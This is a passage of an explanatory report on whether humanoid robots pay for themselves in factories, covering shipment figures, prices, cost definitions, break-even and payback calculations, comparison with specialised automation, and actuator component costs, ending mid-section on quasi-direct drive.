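# The economics of humanoid robots in factories: unit cost, capability and the comparison with cars

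## What humanoid robots are, and the claim that cost holds them back

A humanoid robot has a broadly human body, with a torso, two arms, a head that carries cameras and sensors, and usually two legs. Makers call it general-purpose when the same hardware can do many jobs with new software or training rather than new machinery. Several companies now offer humanoids to factories, and engineers and analysts disagree about why factories have bought so few. Some think the robots cannot yet do enough of the work, while others think they can but cost too much.

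Factories have used robots for decades, mostly industrial arms. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics, 2026) contrasts humanoids with these arms, which are bolted to the floor and repeat one job with great precision, millions of times. Engineers arrange the workplace around the arm so that each part arrives at the same spot in the same position, whereas a humanoid has to walk to the work and find the part. An intermediate type has a human-like upper body on a powered, wheeled base. It does not need to balance on two feet, but it cannot climb stairs. Analysts often count these machines as humanoids. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026), for example, ranks the Chinese company Galbot among the five largest humanoid makers, although Galbot's G1 and S1 both run on wheels.

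The case for giving robots legs, arms and human height is that doors, stairs, shelves, carts and workstations all suit human proportions, so a robot with similar proportions could in principle move from job to job without a rebuilt factory. Figure, an American robot maker, points to its work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its robot handles parts while walking and pulling a heavy cart. Figure says that neither fixed automation nor a standard arm could do that job. But where a task never varies, a specialised machine will almost always do it faster, more cheaply and more reliably, and legs add nothing. That leaves humanoids with the variable work that earlier automation could not do.

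### The industry in late 2026

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 in all of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, Counterpoint forecast that shipments would exceed 50,000 in 2026, and 12,000 in the fourth quarter would be enough to reach that total.

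These totals are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports counts of 22,000 from Counterpoint and 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, counted 36,000 for the same half-year and 35,000 for the whole of 2025, according to 东方财富网's *机构：中国人形机器人企业包揽全球收入前五* (2026). Most of the gap between that 35,000 and Omdia's 13,000 comes from two companies. Frost & Sullivan credits UBTECH with more than 13,800 robots in 2025 and Leju with 4,656, while its figures for Unitree and AgiBot agree with Omdia's. UBTECH's revenue from those robots was 870 million yuan, or about $9,000 each, which is far below the usual price of a full-size humanoid, so Frost & Sullivan probably counts many small machines that other firms leave out. It estimates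 world revenue for 2025 at only $0.5 billion.

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics figures in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). In the third quarter, AgiBot held 28.8% of the world market, Unitree 26.1% and UBTECH 19.8%, according to Counterpoint figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The three tend to sell to different customers. Unitree is strongest in research and education, and AgiBot's small X2 is popular with companies that rent out robots for shows. UBTECH has concentrated on car and electronics plants, though its recent growth also comes from robots that interact with visitors.

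The American makers ship far fewer robots but focus more on industrial work. Figure had delivered more than 350 of its Figure 03 model by April 2026, from a production line with a stated capacity of 12,000 a year. Agility Robotics' Digit has the longest working record of any humanoid. The company counts more than 65,000 hours at customer sites, mostly spent moving plastic boxes. Tesla aims to deliver its Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027. Apptronik has hired the contract manufacturer Jabil to produce its Apollo, and Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai controls, makes Atlas.

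Factories receive a small share of the humanoid robots shipped. Counterpoint assigns 13% of first-half shipments to manufacturing, or roughly 2,900 robots, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and "data production", in which people guide robots through tasks to record training material. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places, and a Counterpoint analyst described industrial use as still mostly experimental. Large announcements need the same careful reading as the shipment counts. Infox.ru wrote that Toyota plans to deploy 400,000 humanoids, but the plan also covers non-humanoid robots and the replacement of existing equipment, as The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026) reported.

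Prices vary even more than the counts. The table combines list prices from *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026), collected in August, with later ones from Modern Robotics. These prices generally exclude tax, shipping and import duty.

| Robot | Maker | Price |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Air | Unitree | $4,900 |
| G1 | Unitree | $13,500 |
| NEO | 1X | $20,000, or $499 a month |
| X2 Neo | AgiBot | $25,600 |
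| H2 | Unitree | $29,900 |
| A2 Lite | AgiBot | $44,560 |
| H2 Plus | Unitree | $100,000 |
| Digit | Agility Robotics | about $200,000 |
| Walker S2, Figure 03, Optimus, Apollo | UBTECH, Figure, Tesla, Apptronik | no public price |

Digit, the most expensive robot, costs about forty times as much as the R1, the cheapest, but they are very different products. The R1 is a light machine that mostly interests developers and hobbyists, while Digit works shifts in warehouses. NEO is a home robot offered for a monthly fee under a robots-as-a-service (RaaS) contract, in which the maker keeps the robot and the customer pays to use it. Most of the robots intended for factories are in the last row, where prices are negotiated privately.

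### What "cost" means

A list price is what the customer pays, which is different from what the maker spends. The word "cost" can refer to at least three different sums. The example here is an invented company that plans to build and sell 3,000 identical robots over three years.

The parts for one robot, whether bought or made by the company, cost $40,000. The list of these parts is called the bill of materials (BOM), a term also used for their total cost. Labour for assembly and testing adds $6,000, and each robot's share of factory overhead, such as rent, power and supervision, adds $4,000. The unit cost, which is what the company spends to produce one robot, is therefore $50,000.

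The company has also spent $60 million on design and software. This is a fixed cost, meaning one that does not grow with each extra robot. (Tooling, the moulds and dies that shape the parts, is another.) To work out how much of it each robot must carry, the company amortises it, or spreads it over all the robots it expects to sell:

full cost per robot = unit cost + fixed cost ÷ number of robots
= $50,000 + $60,000,000 ÷ 3,000
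= $70,000

Suppose a robot sells for $80,000 and costs $50,000 to produce. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, here ($80,000 − $50,000) ÷ $80,000, or 37.5%. It excludes development costs. Subtracting each robot's $20,000 share of those leaves $10,000 for sales staff, warranty repairs and any profit.

So the same robot has a parts cost of $40,000, a unit cost of $50,000, a full cost of $70,000 and a price of $80,000. Only the full cost depends directly on the sales forecast. If the company sells 1,000 robots instead of 3,000, development comes to $60,000 per robot, the full cost rises to $110,000, and the company loses $30,000 on every sale. Its gross margin is still 37.5%. In practice the unit cost would probably rise as well, because small orders of parts cost more per piece. The price does not have to follow any of these costs. A company with patient investors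 might charge $45,000 to win customers, less than it spends on production, and one with no competitors might charge $200,000.

Published estimates do not always distinguish manufacturing cost from the bill of materials (BOM). Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to manufacture, depending on its sophistication, down from an earlier range of $50,000 to $250,000. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives the same $30,000 to $150,000 range for the BOM. Manufacturing cost should include assembly and overhead, which a BOM should exclude, so at least one of the labels is probably imprecise. Neither estimate fits the cheapest robots on the market. Unitree sells the R1 and the G1 for less than half of the lower bound, yet it made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion in the first nine months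 of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

### Edwards's claim

In August 2026 the trade publication The Robot Report ran an opinion article titled *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*. In it, Edwards (2026) writes that the technology is "mostly ready" and that the real obstacle is "robotic unit economics and financial viability". Unit economics here means how much money one robot costs and brings in.

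Edwards argues that robots can now do manipulation tasks that seemed out of reach a few years ago, that their hands, long a weak point, are good enough for many uses, and that people can handle what the robots still can't do. Edwards has little faith in teleoperation, in which one person steers one robot, and prefers a supervisor who watches 50 or more robots and steps in only when one encounters something unusual.

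The problem is the price, which one leading developer, whom Edwards does not name, put at several hundred thousand dollars per robot. (It is a price in the sense above because Edwards treats it as money the factory spends.) At that price, a robot has to work around the clock over several shifts before buying it starts to make sense. But a factory that runs several shifts could spend the same money on specialised automation, which does more work and pays for itself sooner. Edwards writes that in parcel sorting the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 picks an hour, compared with 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised robots. Edwards proposes large-scale production as the remedy, because it would lower the cost of components and spread engineering work over more robots. For that reason, Edwards expects Tesla, with its experience of building cars, to lead the market.

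Edwards is co-founder and chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells warehouse automation for handling parcels, with people supervising the robots. In the article, he favours specialised machines and recommends a style of supervision, both of which are close to what his company sells. He knows this market from the inside and has a stake in how buyers see it.

The claim can mean two things. On the weak reading, factories will not buy humanoids in large numbers at today's prices, however much else improves. This is roughly what the article's title says. On the strong reading, cost matters more than capability, so factories would buy more robots if today's models became much cheaper without improving than if they improved greatly at the same price. Edwards leans towards the strong reading in the opening paragraph, writing that the problem has less to do with intelligence than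 with money.

One can accept the first and reject the second. McKinsey names cost as only one of four conditions for commercial success. The others are better dexterity and mobility, longer uptime, and enough safety to work without fences. McKinsey still sounds like Edwards when it writes that the question is no longer whether humanoids will work but whether they "can scale economically".

The two readings are hard to separate because a buyer weighs the price against the work the robot does. A robot that sorts 1,000 parcels an hour where a rival sorts 3,000 is too slow at one price and might be a bargain at another, so a failed sale can be blamed on either cost or capability. Sales of a robot that is already cheap would help tell the two readings apart. If the strong reading is right, factories should be buying humanoids in quantity wherever the price has fallen far enough, and Unitree already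 lists a full-size one at $29,900.

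## The price at which a humanoid pays for itself

Whether $29,900 is cheap for a factory robot depends on how much work the robot does and on the factory's alternatives, such as keeping a human worker in the job or buying a machine designed for that one task. The break-even price is the highest price at which the buyer is no worse off than with the best alternative.

### From a robot's price to an hourly cost

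Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the comparison is easiest if the robot's cost takes the same form. But an hour of a slow robot's time is worth less than an hour of a person's. The useful unit is the human-equivalent hour, meaning as much work as a person would complete in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour
= (yearly cost of the robot + service + supervision) ÷ (hours worked per year × relative throughput)

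The robot's yearly cost is either a lease fee or the purchase price and installation cost spread over its working life. Service covers software, maintenance and repairs. Supervision is the pay of the people who watch the robots and step in when something goes wrong. Relative throughput is the work the robot completes in an hour divided by the work a person completes in an hour at the same job. Only finished work counts, so relative throughput falls when the robot drops a part that someone else has to pick up. The hours worked depend on utilisation, the share of available hours the robot spends working.

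A robot that costs $80,000 a year in total and works 4,000 hours a year does an hour's worth of a person's work for $20 if it keeps up with a person, or $40 if it works at half that pace. The buyer compares this with the loaded wage, a worker's hourly pay plus benefits, payroll taxes and similar employer costs.

### Agility's lease and purchase terms

To go public by merging with a listed shell company, Agility Robotics had to disclose details of the merger in a Form S-4. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reported from the filing that Agility plans to offer its next model, Digit v5, for lease or sale. The lease is a robots-as-a-service contract with a monthly fee that includes software and maintenance. The first three rows below are Agility's figures, and the rest are calculated from them, assuming a five-year life, 52 working weeks a year and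 a robot that works as fast as a person.

| | Lease | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | $25,000 for deployment | $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment |
| Paid each year | $102,000 ($8,500 a month) | $36,000 for software and maintenance |
| Total over five years | $535,000 | $400,000 |
| Average per year | $107,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost per hour at 120 hours a week | $17 | $13 |
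| Cost per hour at 40 hours a week | $51 | $38 |
| Hours a week needed to match a $30.50 wage | 68 | 50 |

The $30.50 is the loaded wage Agility uses for comparison. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) gives the same $17, $51 and 68 hours for the lease. A leased Digit would cost far more than a worker in a factory that runs a single shift, but less in one that runs two long shifts.

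In *Agility Robotics*, Sankar (2026), who writes for the investment firm Dynamo, thinks the wage is too high for warehouse work. Sankar starts from the median American wage for hand labourers and material movers, about $18.38 an hour, and adds payroll costs or a staffing agency's markup to reach $24 to $28. A robot would then have to work 300 to 350 hours a month, or roughly 70 to 80 hours a week, for its monthly fee alone to match a worker's cost. The deployment fee raises the required hours a little.

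A humanoid may not work enough hours to pay for itself. The current Digit needs about one hour of charging for every two of work, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), which limits it to 16 hours a day, or 112 a week. Even with no other stops, it would fall short of the 120 hours a week in Agility's calculations. Digit v5 should run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine, which would allow about 21 hours a day. The limit would then be how much work the site has for it. Sankar points out that Agility cannot control a customer's shift pattern or slow months.

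All the hourly figures in the table also assume that the robot works at human pace. At half that pace, a leased Digit would have to work 135 hours a week to match the $30.50 wage. At 120 hours a week it would need to reach 56% of a person's pace, and on a single shift of 40 hours a week it would have to work 1.7 times as fast as a person. Agility has not published how many boxes Digit moves in an hour, so 钛媒体 calculated a range using assumed paces. If Digit worked 20 hours every day at a fifth of human pace, its labour would cost 2.3 times as much as a person's, and at a fifteenth of human pace it would cost 6.9 times as much. The range shows that a robot with a low hourly fee can still cost more than a person for the same work if it works slowly enough.

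Leasing costs $135,000 more than buying over five years. The lease customer pays $195,000 less at the start and then $5,500 more each month, which is equivalent to borrowing at roughly 25% a year. Some of the extra cost buys flexibility, because if a better robot appears after three years, a customer whose contract has ended can return the old one. Agility must then find another use for it. Agility also has to pay for the robots long before it collects the fees.

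Few customers have yet paid anything like these prices. Sankar found one completed sale with a stated price in the filing: five robots for $1,050,000, or $210,000 each, to a buyer that is also an investor in Agility. The company's largest order, worth more than $300 million, is for 1,000 Digit v5 robots on a three-year lease, or about $100,000 per robot per year, which is close to the standard rate. But the customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares (warrants) as the robots go to work, so the real price is lower than the fee. According to 钛媒体, the robots have to succeed in one use case after another before the customer takes each new batch, and the two companies negotiate a throughput target for every use case. The size of the order therefore depends, in effect, on how fast the robots work.

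### The break-even price

Setting the robot's hourly cost equal to the wage and rearranging the formula gives the most that a buyer can spend at the start:

break-even outlay = years of life × (wage × hours per year × relative throughput − service − supervision)

The outlay includes deployment, so the break-even price of the robot itself is slightly lower. The part in brackets is the yearly saving, which is the cost of the labour the robot replaces minus the robot's running costs.

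This simple version treats a dollar saved in five years as equal to a dollar spent today, but the buyer could have invested today's dollar or used it to repay debt. Discounting corrects for this by reducing the value of later savings. It multiplies the yearly saving by (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r instead of by n, where r is the yearly discount rate and n is the number of years. For five years at 10%, the multiplier is 3.79 instead of 5. A rate of 10% is moderate for a new kind of machine. Agility hopes to borrow for its own fleet at a lower rate, while Sankar assumes 12%.

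Many buyers use a cruder test, the payback period, which is the upfront cost divided by the yearly saving. A buyer that requires payback within two years will spend at most twice the yearly saving, however long the robot might last. Two years is only an example, because manufacturers seldom publish the payback period they require.

The table applies all three tests to a robot that works 4,000 hours a year, or about 77 hours a week. It uses Agility's $30.50 wage and $36,000 yearly service charge, and assumes a five-year life and, for now, no supervision.

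| Pace compared with a person | Yearly saving | Highest outlay, undiscounted | Highest outlay, discounted at 10% | Highest outlay for two-year payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $86,000 | $430,000 | $326,000 | $172,000 |
| 75% | $55,500 | $277,500 | $210,000 | $111,000 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $125,000 | $95,000 | $50,000 |
| 30% | $600 | $3,000 | $2,300 | $1,200 |

The price a factory can afford to pay for a humanoid falls much faster than the robot's working pace. At human pace, the robot replaces $122,000 of labour a year. At half that pace it replaces $61,000, but the service charge stays at $36,000, so the annual saving drops by 71%, from $86,000 to $25,000. At 30% of human pace, the robot replaces $36,600 of labour a year, which barely covers the service charge.

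Any slower, and no price is low enough. A factory that received the robot as a gift would still lose money by using it, because the service would cost more than the labour it replaced. The minimum pace is:

minimum relative throughput = (service + supervision) ÷ (wage × hours per year)

In this example the minimum pace is 29.5% without supervision. If one person on the same wage watches 50 robots, as Edwards hopes, supervision costs about $2,400 per robot and raises the minimum to only 31.5%. If one person can manage only five robots, supervision costs $24,400 per robot and the minimum is 49.5%. With a full-time operator for every robot, the factory would pay for both a worker and a robot and get at most one worker's output.

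Repairs could have a similar effect. The consultancy Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) estimates that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume use. It is unclear whether Agility's service charge would cover such wear in robots more dexterous than Digit, which has mainly moved boxes so far.

On an assembly line, a slow robot can be worth less than the formula implies. The slowest station sets the pace, so a half-speed robot at one station could halve the whole line's output. The factory could put two robots side by side, but it would need space for both and a way to divide the work between them. Slow robots are easier to use where work can wait, for example when moving boxes between storage areas.

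By the formula, a robot that works 4,000 hours a year for five years is worth $61,000 more, before discounting, for each additional ten percentage points of human pace. A purchased Digit v5, at $220,000 including deployment, breaks even at 66% of human pace. Unitree's $29,900 H2 would break even at 38% if it needed the same deployment and service as Digit. So a robot 85% cheaper than Digit could be about 40% slower and still be worth buying, but not five times slower. Cheaper service would lower the H2's break-even pace further, since service makes up most of its yearly cost in this example.

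These results depend on wages. At Sankar's lower figure of $24 an hour, the most a factory could afford to spend on a half-speed robot falls from $125,000 to $60,000, and the minimum pace rises to 37.5% of a person's. In a country where labour costs $10 an hour, even a robot as fast as a person would replace only $40,000 of labour a year. The factory could then afford to spend only $20,000 on it, unless service were also cheaper there.

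### Why published estimates differ

Agility told investors that a customer who buys a Digit would recover the initial cost in about 1.1 years. 虎嗅网's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026) explains the calculation. A robot that costs $200,000 and works 120 hours a week, replacing labour that costs $30.50 an hour, saves about $190,000 in its first year. This leaves out the $20,000 deployment fee and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which together extend the payback to 1.4 years. How much work the robot does matters more than these fees. The payback rises to 3.7 years if the robot works at half human pace, and to eight years, longer than its expected life, if it works a single 40-hour shift each week at full pace.

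Agility estimates that each robot would save about $670,000 over five years, but this also depends on wages rising by 5% a year. With constant wages, the saving would be about $550,000. Both figures require each robot to work about 31,000 hours, and no Digit has yet come close to that at a customer's site.

The market research firm IDTechEx estimates shorter paybacks in *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, But Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* (2026). In the United States in 2026, it expects a robot to pay for itself in about six months with high utilisation and about 15 months with medium utilisation. It puts the average selling price at $114,700 in 2024 and expects about $37,000 by 2030. If the price falls at a steady rate, it should be around $79,000 in 2026. To recover that in six months, a robot would have to save $157,000 a year. At $30.50 an hour, this means more than 5,000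 hours of work a year at full human pace, even if servicing is free. A 15-month payback needs about 2,100 such hours a year, roughly what one full-time worker does. IDTechEx acknowledges that the result depends on how much valuable work the robot delivers, and it expects large-scale adoption to need better software and integration as well as cheaper hardware.

*The world of humanoids*, by the consultancy Deloitte, gives a much less optimistic estimate for a first purchase. It estimates that an initial fleet of five warehouse robots costs $800,000 to $2 million, or $160,000 to $400,000 each, and takes six years to break even, while each robot added later pays for itself in two. The difference probably comes from the one-time costs of connecting the first robots to the warehouse's software, training staff and redesigning some processes. A company that bought only the first five robots would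 lose money if they lasted five years, as Agility assumes.

Deloitte also estimates that current humanoids are 30% to 50% as productive as a person. In the example above, a robot at the top of that range could pay for itself in two years only if it cost no more than $50,000 including deployment, and one at the bottom would save almost nothing. Deloitte must therefore have assumed more working hours, higher wages or cheaper service to reach its two-year figure. For 2030, it expects robots to cost around $35,000, be more productive and pay for themselves in seven months. Each robot would have to save $60,000 a year after service costs. In the example, it would need to work at 79% of human pace to save that much, so the forecast depends on robots becoming both cheaper and faster.

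Roland Berger's estimate of $2 an hour is the lowest, and it accompanies a projected price of $20,000 to $30,000 for an advanced robot in 2035. Rojas writes that the $2 covers energy, software, network, maintenance and depreciation but excludes the purchase or lease. It cannot include depreciation and exclude the purchase, because depreciation is the purchase price spread over the robot's life. Roland Berger calls the $2 an "hourly operating rate" and does not itemise it, though the name suggests running costs alone.

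Leaving out the purchase would make only a modest difference at the projected price. A $25,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for five years costs $1.25 an hour to buy, which would bring the total to $3.25. A $200,000 robot would cost $10 an hour to buy. The assumption about service costs is harder to meet. Running costs of $2 an hour come to $8,000 a year, less than a quarter of what Agility plans to charge for software and maintenance alone. The estimate is also per hour of robot time. If the robot works at half human pace, $3.25 becomes $6.50 for each hour's worth of human work, which is still far below an American wage. The figure may turn out to be a reasonable forecast for 2035, but buyers cannot rely on it in 2026.

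Buyers have been more cautious than most of these estimates. GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies and was Digit's first commercial customer, had carried out 45 humanoid pilots by August 2026. "We have not achieved ROI [return on investment] on humanoids yet," its chief executive, Kelleher, told analysts, according to FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO’s fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M*. Kelleher thought it was a couple of years away.

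GXO nevertheless agreed in October to use Digit at two more sites, and in November it announced a plan to lease up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). 钛媒体 interprets such deals as a way to gain experience before the robots become cheaper and more capable. A company may sensibly pay more than the break-even price for that experience, but usually for a few robots rather than a thousand. Orders from companies that are still learning are therefore weak evidence that humanoids pay for themselves.

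### Specialised automation as the alternative

A humanoid that costs less than a worker can still be a poor purchase if another machine does the job for even less. The specialised parcel sorters that Edwards describes are 1.3 to nearly 3 times as fast as the best humanoids, which reach about 1,000 picks an hour. A purchased Digit costs about $80,000 a year on Agility's terms. If a humanoid at that price sorted 1,000 parcels an hour, a specialised machine could cost between $104,000 and $240,000 a year and still match its cost per parcel. Over five years, with the same service charge, that allows a purchase price of $340,000 to just over $1 million.

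That holds only if enough parcels arrive to keep the faster machine busy. At a site that receives 1,000 an hour, the extra speed is worth nothing. The slower machines may also have sped up, narrowing the gap. Robots from the Chinese company Robotera reached about 1,200 parcels an hour at a postal centre in Shenzhen, roughly a skilled worker's rate, though 虎嗅网 reports that this took about half a year of on-site engineering.

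For many factory jobs, the specialised alternative to a humanoid is an industrial arm. The arm is often less than half the cost of a complete robot cell, which also needs a gripper, fixtures to hold the parts, safety guarding, perhaps a conveyor, and engineers to program and test it all. When the product changes, the factory can keep the arm but has to pay for much of the rest again. A general-purpose robot should need less new equipment, so it becomes more attractive the more often the work changes.

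How often is often enough depends on the costs. Suppose that an arm costs $30,000 a year, including service, and that every new task requires another $200,000 of equipment and engineering. These are invented figures, and real cells vary widely. The humanoid costs $76,000 a year, from Agility's purchase price and service charge, and each new task costs another $20,000, the same as Agility's deployment fee. If both machines work at the same speed:

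longest time between task changes at which the humanoid wins
= difference in cost per new task ÷ difference in yearly cost
= ($200,000 − $20,000) ÷ ($76,000 − $30,000)
= 3.9 years

If the task changes more often than that, the humanoid is cheaper. If the cell is faster and has enough work to use its speed, the calculation must divide the cell's two costs by the ratio of its speed to the humanoid's before subtracting. The table shows the result for the two ends of Edwards's parcel range, and for a $30,000 humanoid with the same service and deployment charges.

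| Speed of the specialised cell | Humanoid at $200,000 wins if tasks change at least every | Humanoid at $30,000 wins if tasks change at least every |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the humanoid | 3.9 years | 15 years |
| 1.3 times as fast | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| 3 times as fast | 8 months | 18 months |

If the answer is longer than the equipment's five-year life, the humanoid wins even if the task never changes. In this example, a cheap humanoid would therefore beat a cell of similar speed, but it would beat a cell three times as fast only if the work changed every year or so. Car models and many other products stay in production for several years, which favours the cell. A contract manufacturer that makes small batches for many customers might change tasks every few weeks.

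The humanoid's only advantage is that it costs less to switch to a new task, and that difference could shrink. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) taught robot arms to do tight-fitting assembly work, such as inserting connectors, using control software that already contained a model of the arm and of physical contact. In tests on four industrial assembly jobs, setting up a job took between 15 minutes and two days, and the arms needed no special tooling except 3D-printed holders for the parts. If methods like this reduced the cost of a new task on the arm to $20,000, even the $30,000 humanoid would cost $12,000 a year more than the arm, mainly because of service.

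Voigt and Haddadin project that a pair of such arms could do 150% to 200% of a person's daily work. They extrapolated this from tests of a single arm and assumed continuous operation. If they compared a 24-hour day for the arms with an eight-hour shift for the person, the arms would work at half to two-thirds of human pace. A humanoid could also make up for a slower pace with longer hours, but it would first have to match the arm's precision.

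An arm on a fixed base still cannot walk to other work when its own runs out. Roland Berger describes a humanoid that loads a machine during one shift and moves to the logistics area for the next. Under Agility's lease, a robot with a single 40-hour shift of work costs $51 an hour. A second task that fills another 40 hours lowers this to $26, which is below the $30.50 wage if the robot works at human pace in both jobs. Two specialised machines would each stand idle for half of those 80 hours. But the robot has to do both jobs well, and a site where every task runs around the clock gains nothing from a robot that can switch tasks.

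Roland Berger accepts that existing machines can do many of the simplest jobs proposed for humanoids. Wheeled vehicles carry boxes, and arms with cameras pick parts from shelves. It sees more potential in jobs that are still hard to automate, such as collecting the mix of parts needed for one product, hanging parts on conveyors and handling cables or hoses. In these jobs the volumes are often too small, or the parts too variable, to justify a specialised machine. The main alternative to a humanoid is still a human worker, so the price a factory can afford to pay for the robot depends on local wages and on how quickly it can do some of the factory's hardest work.

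## What the parts cost

In the two-year payback example, a factory could spend at most $50,000 on a robot that works at half human pace. McKinsey puts the cost of the parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000, and most of that range is above the factory's limit even before assembly and development are included. The industry usually cites a long-term target of less than $20,000 for the parts.

The table gives McKinsey's shares of parts cost for the five main subsystems and converts them to dollars for a robot with $60,000 of parts, which is close to recent estimates for Tesla's Optimus.

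| Subsystem | Share of BOM | Cost in a $60,000 BOM |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $24,000–36,000 |
| Sensing | 10–20% | $6,000–12,000 |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | $6,000–9,000 |
| Structure | 5–10% | $3,000–6,000 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $3,000–6,000 |

Cooling, wiring and other items make up the remaining 10 to 15%.

Other breakdowns differ, mainly because analysts group the parts differently. McKinsey usually counts the motors in the hands as actuators and the sensors in the fingers as sensing. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) lists hands separately, at 19% of its projected bill of materials for 2030. Linear actuators, which push and pull, make up 27%, and rotary actuators, which turn, make up 24%. Hands and actuators together make up 70%, the top of the 50 to 70% range in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki,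 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Cheaper actuators alone would not be enough to reach the $20,000 target; the rest of the robot would also have to become cheaper or simpler. Roland Berger estimates that actuator costs have to fall by 50 to 90% before humanoids are ready for commercial use. If actuators make up half of a $60,000 bill of materials, the parts would still cost $33,000 to $45,000 after cuts of that size.

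### Inside an actuator

A full-size humanoid has 28 to 44 powered joints, according to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). Optimus has 28 in its body, and its newest hands contain another 50 actuators. If the body joints accounted for all of the $24,000 to $36,000 in the table, each would cost about $860 to $1,290. The real average is lower because that total also covers the hands.

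An electric motor works best when it spins fast with little torque, or turning force, but a shoulder or knee turns slowly and needs a lot of it. Gears convert one into the other. With a 100:1 gear, the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor and with a hundred times the torque, minus friction losses.

Most designs start from a frameless motor, a ring of copper windings and a ring of magnets with no housing, shaft or bearings. Building the rings directly into the joint saves weight and space, but engineers have to design the joint around the motor to keep the rings precisely in line. Suppliers already mass-produce similar motors for electric vehicles, but humanoid makers pay more because they order unusual shapes in small quantities. Agility began with off-the-shelf motors for Digit and had to modify them heavily. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a custom motor and gearbox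 can take a Western company more than three months to develop.

A strain-wave gear, also known as a harmonic drive, achieves a large reduction in a small space. An oval plug turns inside a flexible steel cup that has teeth around its rim. The two ends of the oval press the cup's teeth into a rigid outer ring that has slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth:

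gear ratio = teeth on the cup ÷ difference in teeth
= 200 ÷ 2
= 100

The gear has almost no play, so an arm can stop very close to where it should. But its cup bends twice with every turn of the motor and must do so for years without cracking. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that production takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment and cutting to within thousandths of a millimetre. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive took decades to perfect the process. Its Chinese competitor Leaderdrive sometimes charges a third as much, although many in the industry still consider its gears less reliable.

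Linear actuators push a limb the way a piston would. They often contain a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by smaller threaded rollers that turn the motor's rotation into a straight push. The rollers spread the load over many threads, so the screw can carry much more for its size than the more common ball screw, in which small balls carry the load at a few points of contact. Manufacturers have to grind the threads very precisely, because a few of them will bear most of the load if they don't match closely.

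Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain Report* (2026) lists roller screws as the most expensive single component, at roughly 20% of the bill of materials, or $12,000 in a $60,000 robot. It forecasts that a shortage of grinding capacity will limit production through 2027 and 2028. A robot with only rotary joints avoids the cost of roller screws.

Each joint also needs encoders, which measure its angle. Most new joints have two, one on the motor and one on the far side of the gear. Each encoder is cheap. The second one provides a backup, and the difference between the two readings shows how far the gear has twisted under load, which software can use to estimate the force. One supplier markets its encoders as a replacement for a force sensor.

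Dedicated force sensors cost more. A six-axis sensor, often fitted at the wrist or ankle, measures push in three directions and twist around three axes. Suppliers have to calibrate these sensors with precise equipment, and they have automated little of the work. Carmakers and consumer electronics companies buy few of them, so demand from those industries does little to lower the price.

### Strain-wave gears and quasi-direct drive

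Some makers avoid strain-wave gears by using quasi-direct drive, which combines a larger motor with a simple low-ratio gearbox. MIT's Mini Cheetah, a four-legged research robot, popularised the design in 2018, and Unitree built its business on this design. The table combines figures from Knuhtsen and colleagues with figures from Humanoid.guide.

| | Strain-wave gearing | Quasi-direct drive |
|---|---|---|
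| Typical gear ratio | 50:1 to 160:1 | 5:1 to 20:1 |
| Cost | Higher | Up to 80% lower |
| Efficiency | 85–90% | 95–98% |
| Production | Specialised, about 13 steps | Ordinary gear-cutting machines |
| Holding a heavy load | Small motor needs little current | Large motor can overheat |
| Sensing force | Usually needs a separate sensor | Can use the motor current |

Quasi-direct drive wastes less energy in the gears, yet it overheats sooner under load. The motor has to supply the joint's torque divided by the gear ratio. Its current rises in proportion to that torque, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current:

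heat = current² × resistance

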